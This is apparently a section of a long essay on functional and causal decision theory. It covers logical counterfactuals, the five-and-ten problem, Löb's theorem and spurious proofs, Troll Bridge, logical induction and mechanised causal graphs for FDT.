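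Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that Fiona needs to consider only a narrow class of suppositions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if FDT had a different output. They add that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and working out what follows. But the critics' objection is about this same narrow class. When people think about being predicted, they tend to suppose something contingent, for example that a friend would have trusted them less if they had been less honest. They can be good at this and still be bad at supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have.

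### Learning a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's formula has weaker philosophical foundations than CDT's. Both theories take their graphs as given, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment.

In the slippery pavement example, rain and slipperiness go together, but a wet pavement is slippery 80% of the time whether or not it has rained. This counts against a graph with an extra arrow from rain straight to slipperiness. It doesn't settle which way the remaining arrows point, since the data would also fit a chain from slipperiness to wetness to rain. To settle that, the neighbour can pour out his bucket on days he picks at random. He will find that the pavement becomes slippery more often and the weather stays the same.

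Neither method works for the output of a function on a fixed input. The output never varies, so it has no correlations to observe, and nobody can intervene on it. An engineer could rewrite Fiona's program and see whether the predictor's forecast changed, but Fiona would then be computing a different function. If two calculators have agreed on a thousand sums, we have good reason to expect them to agree on the next one, but we have not observed what either would display if that sum had a different answer.

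Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They say it isn't even clear whether anyone can construct the graph satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. People who disagree about a causal graph can often name an experiment that would settle it, but Carl and Fiona can agree about everything that happens in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about whether to draw the arrow.

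### What a deterministic agent cannot do

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that Carl, like Fiona, imagines impossible things. If his world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature allow him only one act, yet he compares several, just as Fiona compares several outputs when her function allows only one. They say that any principled objection to the idea that Fiona controls her function's output also applies to the idea that Carl controls his act.

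They are right that determinism raises a similar question about control for both, but Carl's hypotheticals are easier to work out. Take a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees, in a room at 16 degrees. Given its wiring, it had to turn the heating on. We can suppose without contradiction that a wire was loose and the heating stayed off, and then use physics to work out how cold the room would have become. But we have no way to work out how cold it would have become if 16 were not less than 18.

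Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT does not require Carl to hold the initial conditions of the world fixed. When Carl imagines acting differently, he can also imagine a slightly different past that leads to that act, so he never has to imagine initial conditions that determine one act while he performs another.

Suppose the predictor studied the past, and Carl imagines taking one box because something was different before the prediction. The predictor would probably have noticed the difference and filled the box, so Carl would lose his argument for taking both. To keep the argument, he needs to imagine a past that stays the same until after the prediction. Lewis allowed for this by supposing a small violation of the laws of nature shortly before the act. A causal decision theorist who rejects that idea needs another way to decide how much of the past to hold fixed, although she never has to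 suppose that arithmetic is different.

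## Five dollars or ten: attempts to compute the missing counterfactual

An agent's hypotheticals can go wrong even when nobody is predicting its choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10. But suppose the agent is a program that can read its own code and compares its options by proving what follows from each.

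The agent is a program that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. A second program, the universe, pays out whatever the agent takes. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

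### A proof that makes itself true

In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the agent doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars". Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will then find a proof of P and, since 5 is more than 0, take the five.
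3. The universe will pay $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent will not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The logician Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that any theory of the relevant kind that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious, although it contains no logical error and nothing the agent later observes will contradict it.

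Löb's theorem seems to permit circular reasoning, but its proof is short. Suppose a theory proves "if C is provable, then C". Using the quining technique that lets Fiona's graph refer to itself, we can write a sentence S meaning "if S is provable, then C". Suppose S is provable. A proof can be checked mechanically, so the theory also proves that S is provable. From S and the provability of S, it derives C, so C is provable and, by our first assumption, true. We have shown that if S is provable, then C. This is what S states, so we have proved S, and C follows. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) asks, as an open problem, whether one could replace S with a whole proof that refers to itself.

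The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if an infallible predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. Suppose the agent takes both boxes if it can prove that this pays more, and one box otherwise. Let P now be "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000, and if I take one, I get $0". If P is provable, the agent takes both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty, and P is true. P is therefore provable by Löb's theorem. With an infallible mechanical blackmailer, a similar agent can prove that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. Both agents choose as Carl does, even though the forecasts depend on their output.

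These agents are biased, since they take the worse option when they find a proof and the better one by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about both bills, then takes whichever bill is better according to the proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes in length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

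People don't have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the ten might imagine that she would have to be blind to take the five, but this absurd prediction does no harm because she still takes the ten. The program's absurd prediction is about the ten, the option it ought to choose.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that avoids this trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each option to see whether Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the option leads to that outcome. It returns the first option that passes.

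In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm starts by looking for an option that provably yields $10. Suppose it checks the five first. Arithmetic could prove that taking the five yields $10 only if it could prove that the agent doesn't take the five, since a false supposition implies everything. But the algorithm would then take the five, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood about a computation whose result it can also prove, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. So the algorithm moves on to the ten, finds a proof that it yields $10, and takes it.

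Soares and Fallenstein credit the general result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014). If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, an agent that uses this algorithm to evaluate its own options takes the best one for which it can prove an outcome.

If an infallible predictor runs a copy of the agent, no option provably yields $1,001,000, but one-boxing provably yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box. If an infallible mechanical blackmailer runs a copy, refusing provably costs nothing, so the agent refuses. This approach has a real advantage over Fiona's graph because nobody has to draw an arrow from the agent's output to the forecast. The proof itself has to establish that the copy returns the same output.

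But the theorem helps only where outcomes are provable. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, and the agent can't prove whether it would be one of them. Refusing has no provable outcome, while paying provably costs $1,000, so the algorithm pays, although Fiona would refuse. If Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, neither option has a provable outcome, and the algorithm returns whichever comes first on its list. We could have the universe program return an average payoff, but then we would have to specify how the probabilities depend on the agent's output.

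The algorithm also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a program to run. They are more worried that arithmetic may be too weak to settle what happens when the predictor also searches for proofs about the agent.

The algorithm also can't reliably evaluate other agents. Suppose a program always returns "Low", although "High" would be worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return "Medium", and therefore also that returning "Medium" would yield 3. The algorithm may then recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it could mean to ask what would happen if it chose "High".

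Even when the proofs are available, predicting well can be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev (2011), two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets her own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that her opponent, an algorithm, is a powerful predictor writes 9, and the algorithm predicts this and writes 1.

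Löb's theorem can also help agents. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the players are programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. If mutual cooperation is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, mutual cooperation is therefore provable, so both cooperate, even if their code differs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* relies on a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so this result does not need an oracle. But these programs follow a fixed rule about what they can prove, so they never have to work out what would have happened if they had defected.

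### Changing the logic

The spurious proof needs both Löb's theorem and the principle that a false supposition implies everything, so one could try to block it by giving up either one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and it offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency. These could let an agent reason more safely about her own beliefs, but she would still need to know what follows from a choice she doesn't make.

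Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give up the other principle. They divide worlds into those that obey classical logic and "anti-logical" worlds that need not. A world in which gold has atomic number 50 belongs to the first group. Gold could not have that number, but we can reason classically from the supposition that it does and conclude that gold would still be a metal. Contradictions hold only in anti-logical worlds, where "A" can be true while "A or B" is false. For each supposition, a selection function picks the relevant worlds, and a conditional is true if its second half holds in all of them.

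Huang and Wen prove that their rules of inference yield all and only the valid arguments, and that a mechanical procedure can check validity. With such a logic, Fiona could suppose that her function returns "two-box" without having to conclude something absurd, such as that box B contains a round square. But she still couldn't work out whether the box would be empty, because the logic allows both a selection function that picks worlds in which the prediction matches her output and one that picks worlds in which it doesn't.

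### Conditioning on an unfinished calculation

Under the evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote, Fiona would condition on her function's output while she was still unsure of it, so she would need probabilities for mathematical statements she hasn't yet proved or refuted. Logical induction, a method developed at MIRI, assigns such probabilities to sentences in a formal language and refines them over time, without requiring the reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it already knows. Demski thinks this goes a long way towards answering the charge that Fiona's probabilities would be incoherent. But he says that so far it has produced only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which agrees with FDT in some problems, including the easy case of one-boxing with a strong predictor, but not in general.

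Demski thinks the lack of logical counterfactuals would count decisively against FDT if some other approach could avoid the problem, but he doubts that any can. For example, if physics is ultimately mathematics, Carl's physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones too.

An agent can give an option some probability and still misjudge it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so going right looks bad. If this is the only reason it goes left, its reasoning has failed.

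One remedy is to make the agent take each option at random now and then, so that its expectations come from experience. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would eventually try the ten and find that it pays $10. This works less well when a predictor or blackmailer always foresees the agent's usual choice but can't foresee its random experiments, because the agent learns from those experiments only what happens when it acts unexpectedly.

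| Usual choice | Result of the usual choice | Result of trying the other |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Taking both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |
| Refusing the blackmailer | $0 | $0 |
| Paying the blackmailer | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

An agent that usually takes one box learns that taking both pays more. Once it has switched, it gets nothing when it experiments with taking one box, so it never switches back. An agent that usually pays the blackmailer learns to keep paying. One that usually refuses gets no letter and has no reason to change, but it has not learned that refusing protects it. If the predictor could also foresee the experiments, each experiment with one box would yield $1,000,000, and the agent would learn to take one box.

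The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* sets up a problem in which the agent and the predictor each have a logical inductor. The predictor's is much more powerful but learns certain random bits later. The predictor also knows exactly what the agent would do if fed false values. This stipulation makes sense because anyone with enough computing power could run the agent's program on inputs it never receives. But Fiona needs to consider a different output for the same input, which no run of her program will produce.

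### Troll bridge

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm is safe from the usual spurious proofs because it would choose any option that arithmetic ruled out, unless it had already found another that led to the best outcome. Many other designs include an explicit "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't do something does it immediately. If the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never takes effect, because the agent can't prove what it won't do.

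The forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results mainly to Sam Eisenstat, shows how this safeguard can fail. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent, and the agent then gets −10. The agent takes the option with the highest payoff it can prove.

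Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing yields at least 0. Since it does cross, these two proofs make its logic inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent wades.

This agent stays off the bridge because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion, where Eve avoids smoking because it would be a symptom of something she can't change. A cautious agent might reasonably stay off the bridge without that certainty, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

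The mistake is clearer when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it conditions on its act, as Eve does, and crosses immediately if it finds that it has given crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent concludes from a similar proof that crossing would be disastrous. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10, because it never weighs the danger against the gain.

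A commenter thought this reasoning sane, because an agent that has proved it should cross has in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The reply was an analogy with chess, in which a player has to work out a move's consequences before she can call it insane. If she instead assumes that only a mad player would make the move, and therefore that she would play badly after making it, she may reject a good move.

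Random experiments don't help if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. *Troll Bridge* claims that an agent using logical induction could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it found the proof and stopped. The post omits the derivation for this version. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

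Agents that reason logically therefore seem to need the chicken rule to avoid the common spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to this rarer kind. According to the post, Eisenstat's example also defeats an earlier proposal that relied on proof lengths. The post suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might let agents do without the rule, but it doesn't offer one.

### Graphs with a node for the rule

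MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, keep Pearl's graphs and add nodes to them. Each ordinary variable gets a second node for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. For an agent's act, the mechanism is her decision rule, which determines what she does on each observation. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor forecasts depends on this rule:

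act ← decision rule → forecasting mechanism → prediction → box B

On their definition, an agent who follows FDT maximizes

E(V | do(RULE = r))

where r is a whole rule. She doesn't condition on what she has seen, so she takes one box whether or not box B is transparent. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss mechanical blackmail, but by their formula she also refuses to pay a perfect blackmailer.

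The predictor has to forecast the agent's rule, or at least what the agent would do on seeing a particular thing. If the boxes were transparent and she tried to forecast the act itself, an agent could falsify every forecast by taking only box B when it was empty and both boxes when it was full. The graph would then contain a loop from the act to the prediction and back.

In these two problems, the agent doesn't have to suppose any false mathematics. She might have had a different rule, and an experimenter could find out what difference that would make by assigning rules to agents at random before the predictor examined them, then counting the full boxes or the blackmail letters. (To answer Carl's question, the experimenter would instead assign acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee.) MacDermott and colleagues suggest the experiment with random rules for updateless CDT, which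 intervenes on the rule but counts only physical effects.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this leaves out. Suppose the twins run identical source code, which a compiler turns into a decision rule for each. Intervening on one twin's rule could mean changing the compiled result on her machine alone, which leaves the other twin unchanged, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes both. Updateless CDT intervenes in the first way and FDT in the second. The table gives their results in this dilemma and in the blackmail case, along with those of updateless EDT, which conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it.

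| | Newcomb's problem | Mechanical blackmail | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | One box | Refuses | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Refuses | Defects |
| FDT | One box | Refuses | Cooperates |

MacDermott and colleagues have no method for learning what would follow from the second kind of change, and they call this FDT's "epistemic problem". So their graphs show which cases need a logical counterfactual but don't provide one.

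They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since an agent can learn what she needs from statistics alone. This version of EDT chooses policies, and it refuses to pay after the termite letter. They say it seems to differ from FDT only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. But it can still choose a policy because choosing it would be good news, as in the example of the cautious people who treat their timber.

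*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to several agents who learn about one another. It includes the functional relations between the players in the counterfactual, whereas game theorists usually assume that the other players' policies would stay the same if one player changed hers. The paper calls the players' choices an "embedded equilibrium" if each is a best response under these counterfactuals, and it gives mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. The players must already agree on how to evaluate counterfactuals, so the relations are an input, as they are in Fiona's graph.

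### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz suggested that an agent could consider each option without assuming any false mathematics, by supposing only that she is the kind of agent who chooses it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares need the false assumption because they have the agent hold fixed, in every hypothetical, that she follows FDT, and he complains that they don't explain why they hold this fixed. His suggestion is brief and no theorem supports it, but we can try it on the cases.

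In the five-and-ten problem, the agent supposes that it is the kind of agent that takes the ten. Such agents get $10, so it takes the ten. The spurious proof doesn't arise as long as the agent lets its code vary with the kind of agent it supposes it is. If it kept its actual code fixed, the supposition could contradict what the code does, which would allow the spurious proof again.

With Newcomb's predictor, Fiona supposes that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. The predictor has examined her and would probably have noticed this, so her expected values are the same as before and she takes one box. With a blackmailer who wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, she still refuses, but only if she leaves the letter out of the supposition. If she also supposes that the letter has arrived, she expects to lose $1,000,000 by refusing. Schwarz's suggestion makes FDT easier to state, but he would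 still object to her refusal.

The suggestion also needs a rule for what else changes when the agent is a different kind of agent. If Fiona treats the kind of agent she is as evidence, being the kind who smokes makes it more likely that she has the lesion. If she treats it as an intervention on her disposition and counts only the effects, she is following updateless CDT. She then has to decide how far back the change goes, since a disposition acquired today would not protect her in Retro Blackmail.

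Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the right answer to the five-and-ten problem is easy to find from outside, because we can put different agents into the problem and see which does best. But to do this, we must already have divided the world into the agent and everything else, which they consider most of the difficulty. When the predictor works from notes about Fiona, we have to decide whether swapping in another agent changes the notes. Ordinary causal reasoning can often settle this, but it gives us no reason to change a distant twin as well. If the twin stays the same, Fiona would defect against her. Schwarz thinks this is right for a selfish agent, but FDT's developers wanted a theory that cooperates.
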